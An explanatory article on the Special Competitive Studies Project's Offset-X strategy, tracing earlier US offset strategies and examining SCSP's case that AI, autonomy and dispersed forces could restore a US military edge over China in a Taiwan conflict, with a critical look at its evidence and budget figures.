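# Offset-X: the Special Competitive Studies Project's plan for an AI-enabled US military advantage over China

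## What is an offset strategy, and where did Offset-X come from?

Offset-X is a strategy for the American armed forces. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit policy group in Washington, first published it in September 2022, expanded it in 2023 and rewrote it in 2025. SCSP argues that China is eroding the military lead the United States has held since the Cold War. It thinks the United States can restore that lead with artificial intelligence, autonomous machines, better software and small, dispersed units, without trying to match China ship for ship.

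The opponent is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. American planners worry most about a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Geography favours the PLA there because its troops would only have to cross a strait, while American forces would have to cross an ocean and then operate from bases and ships within range of Chinese missiles. *The Next Offset* (2025), a chapter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that American forces would have hours or days to act before an invasion became too hard to reverse. Each side would fight through a battle network, which consists of the sensors that find targets, the commanders who decide what to do about them, the communications that connect them, the weapons that strike, and the supplies that keep all of it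 running. SCSP expects the American network to be the PLA's main target.

### Cancelling an advantage without matching it

An offset strategy is a way to counter an opponent's military advantage, such as having more soldiers, tanks or ships, or being closer to the battlefield, when matching it would cost too much. The disadvantaged side looks for a different strength, usually in technology, that makes the opponent's advantage matter less. CSIS includes affordability in its definition and adds that the technology must serve an operational concept, meaning a worked-out way of fighting a particular campaign. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), SCSP's president emphasizes time, describing an offset as a long competition in which one side makes investments that force the other to spend money where it is weak.

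Americans usually count three offset strategies before Offset-X. The first was President Eisenhower's New Look. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops in Europe as the United States and its main allies. Eisenhower thought that tripling the Western armies would cripple the American economy, and the Europeans could not or would not pay for it either. He relied on nuclear weapons instead. If the Red Army invaded, the United States would respond with nuclear strikes, including on troops advancing through West Germany. The administration spent money on missiles and bombers, and in 1956 it asked Congress for $248.5 million to raise B-52 production from 17 aircraft a month to 20. The threat became less credible as the Soviet arsenal grew, because few people believed that an American president would start a nuclear war over a limited attack. President Kennedy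 replaced the New Look with a policy that gave him more ways to respond.

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear weapons and still had about three times NATO's conventional strength in central Europe. Soviet commanders planned to attack in successive waves, each exploiting the gains of the one before. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, wanted to be able to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. This required sensors that could find targets far behind the lines, computers and data links that could relay their locations quickly, and guided weapons accurate enough to hit moving tanks. Perry wanted to strike targets 30 to 50 kilometres beyond the front line. The same effort also produced stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and cruise missiles, and in 1982 the Army published a doctrine,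 AirLand Battle, for fighting with the new equipment. The doctrine was never tested against a Soviet invasion. The weapons became famous in 1991, when an American-led coalition beat Iraq within six weeks, though Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet Union's.

This sequence is partly a later invention. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset, and only a few people, Brown among them, called the 1970s programme an offset. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) found in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's Joint History Office, that the numbering caught on when officials wanted to argue for a third. They also point out that the two precedents are uncertain evidence, because the invasion never came and nobody can show that either offset would have stopped it.

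### Robert Work and the Third Offset

Robert Work did more than any other official to promote the third offset strategy. A retired Marine artillery colonel, he had written for years at Washington think tanks about unmanned aircraft and future war. In May 2014 he became deputy secretary of defence, the second-highest post in the Pentagon. He believed that China and Russia had nearly caught up in guided missiles and the networks that direct them while the United States was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their long-range missiles and air defences could now keep American forces out of a region, a problem the Pentagon calls anti-access/area denial. Work took his vocabulary from a YouTube video in which Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the stealth programme, described how the United States had twice used technology to offset Soviet numbers.

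Work put most of his hopes in autonomy and AI. He expected machines that sorted information and acted on it quickly to let an American battle network see, decide and strike before the other side could. He thought the military would also need new ways of fighting, and closer ties with Silicon Valley because commercial firms, rather than government laboratories, now produced most new technology. He also wanted the government to treat China and Russia as competitors, though the Obama White House still avoided calling China one.

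In June 2014 Work and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, divided the effort into five strands: strategy, operational concepts, innovation, wargames, and the choice of which new capabilities to reveal as a deterrent and which to hide for use in war. The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the programme that November. A panel of 15 to 20 senior officers and officials met every quarter, and a more junior group, the Breakfast Club, met twice a month at 8.30am to draft papers and set the agenda. Some of those attending intended to wait the programme out. The armed services in particular feared that spending on new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships.

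The panel oversaw three demonstration projects. The best known, Project Maven, began in April 2017 and used machine learning to go through drone footage from Iraq and Syria faster than human analysts could. The Defense Innovation Unit, which Hagel's successor Ashton Carter first proposed in public in 2015, bought from technology firms and took about 60 days on average to sign a contract. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had set up in 2012, found new uses for weapons the Pentagon already owned. For example, it adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, to sink ships.

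Work left in July 2017, and his committees ended soon afterward. His successor chaired the senior panel once, and it last met in mid-2018. Both offices became permanent, however, and in 2019 Congress blocked an attempt to fold the Strategic Capabilities Office into a larger agency. The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as the main American security concern and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies.

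Gentile and colleagues conclude that Work changed how the Pentagon thought about its rivals and about industry. They do not find that he produced weapons that offset anything China or Russia had, and they leave open whether that will ever happen. Even the favourable conclusion calls for some caution, because they relied heavily on interviews with people who had run the effort, including Work and Bajraktari. They also concede that nobody can show that the effort led directly to the 2018 strategy.

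### The people behind Offset-X

Bajraktari went on to serve as chief of staff to the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, and then as executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, led the commission, which Congress had created to study what AI meant for national security. In 2021 the two men founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), with Schmidt as chair and Bajraktari as president, and took some of the commission's staff with them. Their preface to SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) says they did so because the commission had dealt with AI, but a contest with China would also depend on a wider group of technologies, and somebody had to draw up plans for those.

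Unlike the commission, SCSP is privately funded. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, described it as a private foundation with ties to well-known figures in Washington defence circles. Its founders modelled it on the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, in which Nelson Rockefeller gathered leading figures from business, universities and government to set a national agenda for the Cold War. Henry Kissinger, who had directed that project, contributed a letter to SCSP's first report. SCSP divided its work among six panels, on technology, the economy, society, foreign policy, intelligence and defence.

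Work sits on the board of advisers. The other members in 2022 were Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the armed services committee of the House of Representatives. The first report from the Special Competitive Studies Project's defence panel, *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, lists Work's other former aide, Greg Grant, as a special contributor. SCSP's staff wrote the text, and they note that it does not represent a consensus of all their advisers. Still, three of the people who had designed the Third Offset in 2014 had a part in its successor. Bajraktari told Manea that Offset-X should take the technologies Work had already picked out and put them into service quickly and in large numbers, rather than look for another technological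 revolution.

### Four reports in three years

*Mid-Decade Challenges*, published on 12 September 2022, covered the whole technological contest with China, from energy to biotechnology, and gave defence one of its seven chapters. SCSP had consulted more than 225 experts in panel and board meetings over the previous year. It meant the report to explain why the United States should act and what it should aim for, and left the question of how for later. SCSP treated 2025 to 2030 as the decisive years. The report already used the name Offset-X, which Roll Call's *High-tech competition with China should be focus, report urges* (2022) highlighted on the day of publication.

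The defence panel's report followed in October 2022 and turned the chapter into ten initiatives, beginning with dispersed forces and closer cooperation between people and machines. SCSP meant the report for Congress as much as for the Pentagon. It wanted the strategy to be the framework for the next National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. In *SCSP's Defense Panel Releases Interim Panel Report*, Work also recommended the strategy to Congress and the administration as a guide to future defence budgets.

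SCSP explains the name in a footnote to the October report. It wanted the analogy with the earlier offsets but chose "X" over "Fourth Offset" because a number might suggest a complete programme or a lasting achievement. The ten initiatives were only a partial list, and SCSP expected the PLA to adapt, so any advantage would be temporary and the strategy would need regular revision. In the same footnote, SCSP credits all three earlier offsets with "great results", a stronger claim than RAND's historians made for any of them.

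SCSP describes Offset-X as a "competitive strategy" that names some of the building blocks the Pentagon should put in place to regain and keep a technological lead. It says Offset-X is not a war plan, an operational concept, a wish list of things to buy or a research blueprint. If CSIS is right that an offset has to begin with a specific operational problem, such as how to stop an invasion fleet on its way to Taiwan, then the 2022 report left out the first step and offered components for a plan that somebody else would have to write.

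The panel's second report, *Offset-X: Closing the Deterrence Gap and Building the Future Joint Force*, came out in May 2023 and partly filled the hole. The "gap" is the period in the second half of the 2020s when American forces might fail to convince China that an attack would not succeed. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's announcement of the report, *SCSP’s Defense Panel Releases “OFFSET-X”*, the panel's director, Justin Lynch, warned that the American military faced possible conventional defeat for the first time in decades. The report therefore sets out capabilities that the armed forces should adopt by 2027, describes the force they should build after that, and separates steps that would help soon from those that would take longer.

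*Offset-X Evolved* appeared in September 2025. On September 18, Ylber Bajraktari, SCSP's vice-president for policy, and James Ryseff, who co-wrote the report, answered questions from the Defense Writers Group (2025), a forum for journalists who cover the military. *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command* (Waterman, 2025) describes the strategy as a bet on sensors, AI and autonomy. SCSP returned to the subject because the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and the Red Sea had shown how fast drones and AI were changing combat, and because it found the Pentagon's progress uneven. The new report opens with a fictional history of a 2027 war over Taiwan that the United States loses. It also outlines a concept for how the American services should fight together, which the 2022 report had explicitly declined to provide.

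Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025), in *Offset-X Evolved*, also explain why the United States should choose an offset. They think the country can no longer beat every plausible enemy at once, as it could have after the Cold War. They also judge "overmatch", meaning a force big enough to overpower any single rival, including China, to be out of reach. Withdrawal from alliances, in their view, would tempt China, Russia and Iran to fill the space. That leaves an offset, which they recommend partly because it would cost less than a general build-up. Because they argue by elimination, their case depends on how fairly they have treated the options they reject. They are also inconsistent, since a few pages after dismissing overmatch as unattainable, they present their own concept for future warfare as a way to "maintain U.S. warfighting overmatch".

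## Why does SCSP say the American military lead over China is closing?

SCSP's argument starts with the sensors, data links and guided weapons that American forces used against Iraq in 1991. The PLA has studied this way of fighting, which it calls "informatized warfare", ever since. SCSP's defence panel thinks the PLA has worked hard to build its own version, with precision weapons and a battle network to direct them.

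China also built weapons to keep American forces away. *Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a growing stock of medium- and long-range missiles that can hit American bases, ships and the routes between them, and air defences dense enough to threaten arriving reinforcements. In the Gulf, the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders were able to assemble their forces somewhere safe and win control of the air before attacking a weakened enemy. Around Taiwan they would have neither the time nor the safe bases to do this, and would have to strike the PLA's most important targets before controlling the air.

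### Breaking the network

The PLA decided that American forces depend above all on the networks that connect them. It responded with system destruction warfare, which aims to break the opponent's battle network so that even undamaged ships and aircraft cannot fight together. The PLA would use missiles, jamming and cyberattacks to interrupt the flow of information, disrupt the timing with which commanders order strikes and check the results, and disable the parts of the network that the rest depends on. SCSP takes this account largely from a 2018 RAND study by Jeffrey Engstrom.

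Lynch and colleagues expect the PLA to attack sensors, command and supply, roughly in that order, though some attacks could come at the same time. Suppose an American commander wants to sink the ships carrying Chinese troops to Taiwan. The PLA jams or destroys the satellites and radars that track the fleet, so the commander loses track of it. A submarine may still spot some of the ships, but the PLA has also cut communications links and struck the headquarters, so the submarine's report never reaches the bombers that carry anti-ship missiles. A few crews get the position by another route and fire what they have. They return to a base where Chinese missiles have hit the fuel depot and a cyberattack has scrambled the orders for new munitions. By this point the United States might have lost few ships or aircraft, but it still could not stop the landing.

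In 2015 China created a Strategic Support Force to bring cyber, electronic, psychological and space operations under one organization for attacks of this kind. It broke up the force in 2024 and divided its work among separate branches.

So far the PLA has been catching up with an American invention and learning to attack it. It hopes to get ahead with intelligentized warfare, which relies on AI, large amounts of data and autonomous machines. Lynch and colleagues give it four features: processing more information, deciding faster, attacking in swarms, and cognitive warfare, or influencing how the enemy's leaders, soldiers and civilians think. SCSP's defence panel cites a 2022 article from the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that describes a shift from the big eating the small to the fast eating the slow. SCSP fears that if the PLA moves first, it could overtake the United States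 instead of drawing level.

If the PLA runs on data and AI, it will depend on its networks at least as much as the US military does, and be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. SCSP recognizes this and wants the United States to prepare to disrupt Chinese command systems.

### 2027, 2030 and the closing window

SCSP has kept to roughly the same dates since 2022 but has changed its account of why they matter. *Mid-Decade Challenges* called 2025 to 2030 a "critical window", mainly for China. It argued that Beijing had to carry out its plans before an ageing population and a weaker economy limited what it could do, and that its leaders knew this and might take more risks before 2030 as a result. It also cited the US political calendar, since a presidential term would begin in 2025 and only one full session of Congress remained before then to pass new laws.

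By May 2023 SCSP was calling the same years, 2025 to 2030, an American "window of vulnerability", the period of the deterrence gap. Lynch and colleagues link it to the PLA's goal of combining mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare by 2027, which would put China in a position to take Taiwan by force. They say the United States would struggle to respond in time because the Pentagon takes 5 to 15 years to design a new force and 2 to 7 to develop one. It would therefore fight a war in this decade mostly with equipment and units that earlier planners had chosen.

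In September 2025 Lyons and colleagues called the decade "a closing window" and told the military to move as if the country were already under attack. By then the concern was that America was running out of time to act. These three ideas are compatible, but each needs its own evidence. For example, China's population could shrink as projected without making its leaders reckless.

The 2027 date refers to China's ability to invade, which is separate from its intent. SCSP stated that the PLA was building the means for a full invasion, citing a 2021 article about General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer. The headline reported that China wanted the capability by 2027 and that Milley saw no near-term intent to invade. SCSP kept this distinction by writing that the PLA would be able to invade "should CCP leadership decide to do so". The distinction is easier to miss in the 2025 report,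 which opens with a war in 2027.

### The fictional war of 2027

Lyons and colleagues call their scenario "strictly hypothetical, but also plausible". Chinese forces hold ever larger exercises around Taiwan for months. American ships and aircraft cannot stay on high alert for that long and go in for repairs one by one. When the attack comes, cyberattacks disrupt ports and other supply points in East Asia and the United States. China loses large numbers of drones, uncrewed ships and smart mines, but the United States cannot replace the F-35 fighters, B-21 bombers and submarines it loses. Thousands of cheap American drones, placed in the region beforehand, disrupt the landing as planned, but they run out within days, when American factories are only starting to make more. Chinese factories are already at full production, and China achieves its aims.

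The authors then give five causes of the defeat:

- The Pentagon spent too little on technologies that already worked and were improving quickly, such as drones. It put most of its money into new versions of Cold War aircraft and ships.
- It experimented too little, and had no quick way to get reports of faults from the front to the engineers who could fix them.
- Nobody had the job of working out how the services would fight together, so each prepared for its own war.
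- Washington treated Chinese hacking, jamming, disinformation and cable-cutting as separate nuisances and was slow to respond to them as a campaign.
- Allies in the region lacked the modern sensors, software and autonomous weapons to contribute much.

Some of SCSP's supporting facts are real. Start-ups received less than 1 per cent of defence procurement, and more than 80 per cent of the Pentagon's money for drones was budgeted for research rather than purchases. In Ukraine, by contrast, volunteers could return an improved drone to a front-line unit within 24 to 72 hours. These figures are decent evidence that the Pentagon buys and adapts slowly, but not that it would lose a war.

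The scenario illustrates SCSP's claim but does not test it, because SCSP decided who would win before writing it and no opposing player had a chance to disrupt the plan. It is also hard to reconcile with SCSP's finding that modern battlefields are so full of sensors and drones that the defender usually has the advantage, because in a war over Taiwan China would be the attacker and would have to get an invasion fleet across open water.

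SCSP claims that China is catching up, that the United States could lose, and that there is a deadline. These claims need different evidence, because China could be catching up and still be unable to take Taiwan, or could become able to take it without having chosen a date.

### Is China catching up?

Other sources support the claim that the lead is closing in weapons and spending. The Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, described growing capabilities in cyber operations, space and nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, stresses that this progress continued while Xi Jinping was purging senior officers and investigating the arms industry. In December 2026 a Washington defence consultancy estimated that China spends more each year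 on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. One year's spending does not show which force is better, since the United States has been buying advanced equipment for far longer.

The evidence on military AI is more mixed. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who says Chinese academics write frankly that China cannot currently close the overall gap with the United States. The PLA is adding AI for specific uses, such as software to cover blind spots in a frigate's air defences. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told the same outlet that Chinese commanders especially want AI that helps with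 decisions, because most of their personnel have never been in combat. American forces, meanwhile, have been using AI to pick targets and plan missions in the war with Iran.

Yet Bresnick and two colleagues argued in March 2026 that the PLA's AI strategy is working, and that it has moved from talk to usable systems for command, sensing, targeting and drones. According to an AI-assisted summary by Shimabukuro (2026), they based this view on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals and nearly 3,000 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. These records are better evidence than speeches about intelligentized warfare because they show what the PLA is trying to buy, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the purchases would work in a war.

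Drone swarms are the most likely exception to the American lead. The PLA identified them in 2021 as an area where it could surpass the United States even though its drone technology was worse overall, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. The first related patent application that researchers have traced to the PLA dates from 2009. In January 2026 a PLA institution ran a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. One Taiwan-based analyst told Defense News that China may already be ahead in AI for swarms. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, a US Army War College analysis by McCauley, discusses a March 2026 article in the *PLA Daily* newspaper on winning through large-scale swarm attacks, which would force opponents to spend more on cheap defences.

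The evidence for a Chinese lead is still thin. It consists of one analyst's judgement and a test that Chinese state television chose to broadcast. A swarm that flies well in a test may do badly when jammed. Lynch and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the drones used in Ukraine in the first months of the war were lost, mostly to electronic countermeasures.

### Could the United States lose?

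Lynch and colleagues cite "multiple wargames" as grounds for wide agreement on how to defend Taiwan, but they report no results. The best-known public series is in *The First Battle of the Next War*, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published through CSIS in January 2023. They ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026, varying the assumptions. In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, usually including two American aircraft carriers. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The CSIS report concludes that American forces would have to join in immediately, use their bases in Japan and have plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles.

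Defeat was possible in these games, but it was not the usual result. The games do support SCSP's point about losses, because a country that loses two carriers in a few weeks will not replace them before the war ends. The results also depend on guesses about how well each side's weapons and officers would perform, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, try to reduce that uncertainty by interviewing military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They call China a formidable challenge and find that its military has improved in almost every area, but they think it would have serious trouble in several. Chinese units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree at a bad moment. The navy is weak at finding submarines.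 Corruption has led to defective weapons and faked training certificates, and the purges have removed many operational commanders.

Jones and colleagues find that the PLA may struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means finding, hitting and checking targets that it did not plan for in advance. The PLA can plan strikes on large bases and headquarters years ahead because they do not move, but it cannot do this for a missile unit that changes position every few hours. If Jones and colleagues are right, system destruction would work better against the current American force than against the scattered one that SCSP wants. Their study has its own bias, which they acknowledge. They set out to look for weaknesses because most other work on the PLA concentrates on its strengths.

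Lynch and colleagues still credit the United States with more experience of joint operations, more initiative among junior leaders, better logistics and far more allies than China. The evidence as a whole suggests that the United States could lose, particularly if it arrived late or without Japan, but not that defeat is likely.

### Is there a deadline?

The American government has given two assessments of China's plans for Taiwan that seem to conflict. The Pentagon wrote in its December 2025 report, excerpted in Small Wars Journal, that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The PLA's two other goals for that year are to counterbalance the United States in nuclear and other strategic forces and to deter or control other countries in the region. Three months later, the intelligence agencies reported that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade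 in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026).

Both assessments can be true, because the Pentagon was describing what China wants to be able to do and the intelligence agencies were describing what it plans to do. The Pentagon's report also described Chinese leaders as still unsure whether the PLA could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States, according to Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service. The intelligence agencies added that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as "extremely challenging", with a high risk of failure, in a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). These doubts suggest that deterrence was still working in early 2026, in the middle of the period when SCSP had feared it would not. It may not last, because China's plans could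 change quickly and Beijing still says publicly that unification must come by 2049.

Many people in Washington nonetheless came to treat 2027 as a date for war. Fox News' *US intel finds no China plan invade Taiwan 2027 despite military buildup* traces this idea, known as the "Davidson Window", to a 2021 warning by Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led American forces in the Pacific. SCSP's 2022 and 2023 reports mostly use 2027 as a target date for Chinese capabilities. Its stronger argument for hurry doesn't depend on a Chinese timetable. If a new force takes 5 to 15 years to design, the Pentagon has to start long before it knows whether a war is coming. But that would be just as true in any other decade, so it doesn't explain why the years from 2025 to 2030 should decide the contest.

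## What does Offset-X propose, and how is it meant to work?

Offset-X assumes that China can copy American technology. In its 2022 report, the Special Competitive Studies Project therefore looked for strengths that come from American institutions and experience, and asked how new technology could help the US use them more fully. For example, if both sides have the same drone, the side whose sergeants can decide for themselves how to use it should still do better.

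SCSP named five US strengths: experience with joint operations, initiative among junior leaders, logistics, alliances (China's only formal ally is North Korea) and an open society. SCSP thinks an open society produces a military that stays out of politics, while the PLA tends to promote officers for loyalty and discourages them from reporting bad news.

SCSP attached some warnings to this list. Nobody has seriously attacked American supply lines between continents since the Second World War, and some allies might refuse to let American forces fight from their territory. In the 2025 report's fictional war, many commanders with combat experience have retired by 2027, several Southeast Asian governments refuse the use of their bases and airspace, and allied ships and aircraft fight separately. Lyons and colleagues compare the American defence bureaucracy to the central planning that the country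 outmanoeuvred in the Cold War. Combat experience is probably the least durable of the five strengths, because it is lost when the people who have it leave. It would also matter less if China succeeded in using AI to make up for its officers' lack of it.

### Small units that can fight alone

SCSP wants to spread American forces across small units, some within range of Chinese weapons. Each unit would have its own sensors, transport, and anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. The PLA would then have to find and hit many targets to do the damage it could now do by hitting a few. Cheap uncrewed craft would add more targets.

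Spreading out would achieve little if every unit had to wait for orders from a headquarters that the PLA had already destroyed. SCSP therefore wants the units to be "network-based", a term Lynch and colleagues use for how people make decisions, not for a central computer network. Units share information directly with their neighbours and keep working towards the commander's general aim when communications fail. A submarine that had lost contact with headquarters could tell a missile team on a nearby island where Chinese landing ships were, and the team would already have the authority to fire. SCSP wants forces to practise this in large exercises where communications work only part of the time.

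SCSP's main evidence is Ukraine, where small, well-connected units held off a more rigid Russian army in 2022. But Ukrainian units fought on their own soil and could get supplies overland. American teams on Pacific islands would depend on ships and aircraft that the PLA would try to stop.

### Sharing the work with machines

SCSP divides this proposal into two parts. In human-machine collaboration, machines help people think. For example, software might sort thousands of sensor reports and suggest several plans for an officer to choose from. In human-machine teaming, people and autonomous machines fight together. For example, soldiers might send robots ahead to find the enemy and draw fire.

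In both cases people do what they are better at, such as judging unfamiliar situations, while machines process large amounts of data or repeat a task precisely. Lynch and colleagues give the example of ATLAS, an Army system that partly automates finding and engaging targets. It was meant to let a crew engage three targets in the time it had needed for one. Teaming would also change how many people a weapon requires. A ship today needs many sailors, but a single operator might direct a swarm of drones. Because few of the attackers would be human, a commander could then order an attack in which most of them would be destroyed.

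The 2022 report called for the first teaming systems to be ready for use by 2025, and for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to produce collaboration tools that the military could field by 2027. Both were to be part of daily operations at every level by 2030. SCSP also proposed a scorecard to track each service's progress and wanted to let commands keep any money they saved.

SCSP acknowledges that the connection between person and machine is a weak point. An enemy who fed the system false data could mislead its operators, or make them distrust it so much that they stopped using it.

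### Updating software and surviving damage

When Russia tried to jam Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine relied on, a quick software update got around the jamming. SCSP wants American forces to be able to change their weapons, sensors and AI models just as quickly. It thinks the side that updates faster will often win, because each new tactic or jammer will work only until the other side adapts.

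The biggest obstacle Offset-X identifies is the "authorization to operate", a security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Lynch and colleagues would let defence agencies accept an approval that another agency has already granted, and would stop holding every program to the strictest standard. They also want front-line units to write some of their own software, and they propose military careers for programmers and data scientists, who currently have few ways to be promoted for technical skill.

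The resilience proposal is SCSP's most direct answer to system destruction warfare. The military would keep spare sensors, communications links and supply routes, protect them against cyberattack, and buy cheap replacements in large numbers. Lynch and colleagues suggest low-profile robot boats to carry supplies, portable kits to repair runways and 3D printers to make spare parts. They want American forces to fight to keep the network running but be able to operate without it.

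This conflicts with the rest of the plan, since AI and drones increase the military's need for data links. SCSP tries to resolve this by giving individual units more computing power and authority. That would help a unit use the information it already had, but it wouldn't show where a fleet had gone after the unit's sensors lost contact.

### The other six initiatives

The remaining proposals receive less detail:

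- **Censorship.** During a war the United States would help Chinese citizens get around automated censors. SCSP hopes that the leadership would then have to give more attention to control at home and less to the fighting.
- **Command systems.** American forces would disrupt the PLA's communications so that its units could not coordinate an attack, while protecting their own against the same treatment.
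- **War planning.** Plans now start from the weapons the military already owns. SCSP would add an assessment of whether industry could replace what a war used up, and alternative plans built around new technology.
- **Allies.** The United States would build a shared surveillance network with its allies and connect their command systems to its own. This would require Washington to accept more risk in sharing secrets and technology.
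- **Public-private partnership.** Government, industry, universities, investors and civil society would work towards agreed goals, partly to get commercial technology into the military sooner.
- **Counter-autonomy.** The military would learn to take over, deceive or destroy Chinese autonomous systems. Corrupting their data might also make Chinese troops stop trusting them.

The proposal to get past Chinese censorship is the most speculative. It depends on people in China turning against their government's war when they get outside information, but they might rally behind the war instead.

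### From ten initiatives to a fighting force

In their 2023 report, Lynch and colleagues tried to turn this list into a force that could deter an attack. They set five objectives for it: make war cheaper for the United States and costlier for China, make the PLA's investments less useful, increase its planners' uncertainty, move risk from people and expensive equipment to cheap machines, and improve the ability of American and allied forces to reach the region. They emphasize uncertainty because they think the PLA relies on detailed advance plans. If American forces could attack from many directions, Chinese leaders would have to plan for more possibilities and would have less reason to be confident of winning.

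The report then lists what the force would need for each of the military's standard functions, such as intelligence, firepower and supply. It adds a new function, adaptation, so that somebody would be responsible for learning from the fighting and changing equipment and tactics. It also describes nine characteristics of the future force. Four (dispersed units, teamwork with machines, better software and easily updated equipment) develop the 2022 proposals. The others cover data-based decisions, control of information, the use of radio frequencies, leadership, and a preference for "payloads over platforms".

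A platform is a ship, aircraft or vehicle, and a payload is what it carries, such as a missile, sensor or jammer. Because new platforms take a long time to build, Lynch and colleagues think the military can improve sooner by putting new payloads on old ones. They want standard connections so that the same payload fits many platforms, including commercial and allied ones. Although a better missile doesn't make the ship carrying it harder to sink, this is probably the report's most practical advice for the 2020s because it works with the force the United States already has.

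### Sensors, AI and autonomy

In 2025 Lyons and colleagues reorganized the strategy around three technologies, each of which would provide an advantage:

- Large numbers of **sensors**, from satellites to underwater microphones, would give American forces better information.
- **AI** would help them make decisions faster.
- **Autonomous weapons** in large numbers would give them more destructive power at lower cost.

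Offset-X illustrates the sequence with an attack on an American aircraft carrier group and a Patriot air-defence battery on allied territory. Sensors detect the missile launches, and an AI system compares the threats and suggests which fighters should go after the launchers, which ships should shoot down the missiles and which radar should guide the Patriot battery. Human commanders approve or change the plan, and the units carry it out before the missiles arrive. In the existing system, each unit might deal with its own threat while its officers tried to coordinate with the others.

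The speed comes from linking any sensor to any weapon in what the military calls a "kill web". Lyons and colleagues would extend the web to laboratories and factories so that engineers could see what was failing in combat and fix it. They accept that China would attack these links and that commanders could never count on seeing everything. The example still assumes that enough of the network survives for the AI to receive accurate data, which the PLA would try to prevent.

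Dynamic deterrence would use the same technologies before a war. The United States now responds to China's pressure on its neighbours with expensive ships and aircraft that can stay only briefly. SCSP proposes that it keep large numbers of cheap autonomous vehicles near Chinese forces, under the water, on the surface, in the air and on land, and send more when tension rises. These would help keep sea routes open and reassure allies. SCSP also wants more aggressive cyber and information operations, in proportion to what China does.

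SCSP expects daily contact with the PLA to improve the American force as well. Planners would learn how the PLA reacts, and engineers would hear sooner what needed fixing. SCSP concedes that operating so close raises the risk of an accident or miscalculation but considers the benefits worth it. It gives less attention to what the PLA would learn. Chinese crews would see American drones every day and could practise jamming them. Dynamic deterrence would also make it harder to choose what to show an opponent and what to hide, a choice that Robert Work's team had treated as a subject of its own in 2014.

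### Money and new commands

Lyons and colleagues want each service to spend at least 20 per cent of its procurement budget on "evolving" technologies such as drones, which are already in use and improving fast. They distinguish these from "emerging" technologies, such as quantum sensors, and "established" ones, such as tanks, for which each further improvement costs more and adds less. The 20 per cent would pay for promising equipment that is now dropped when its research contract ends. It would also give investors a reason to build factories, much as government airmail contracts helped the aviation industry in the 1920s.

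Offset-X would put a further 1 per cent of the whole defence budget, rising over time, into an innovation fund. The defence secretary could spend it on trials and promising prototypes without waiting for the annual budget. Lyons and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at either percentage.

The sums depend on which budget Congress passes for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The administration requested $257.6 billion for procurement in the regular budget and another $155.5 billion through a separate bill, according to Cushman's *Pentagon budget 2027*. A fifth of the regular amount is about $51.5 billion, and a fifth of the combined amount is about $82.6 billion. Both figures are slightly too high for SCSP's proposal because defence agencies outside the services do some of the buying.

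The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the whole department's request at $1,450 billion, of which $350 billion depends on the separate bill. One per cent would be $14.5 billion with that bill and $11 billion without it. The lower figure is more realistic. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

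SCSP rightly calls the 1 per cent modest, but the 20 per cent is a much larger demand. Unless the budget grew, tens of billions of dollars would have to come from the services' planned purchases of ships, aircraft and other equipment.

SCSP also proposes two new commands. A Joint Warfare and Innovation Command would work out how the services should fight together and have enough authority over development and purchasing to get the equipment they need. SCSP says the new command must not become another Joint Forces Command, an earlier body whose purpose SCSP considers unclear even in hindsight. A US Digital Command, with a Digital Warfare Corps inside it, would defend American interests in the digital domain and recruit technical experts who might otherwise work in industry. SCSP leaves open how the Digital Command would fit with the existing US Cyber Command.

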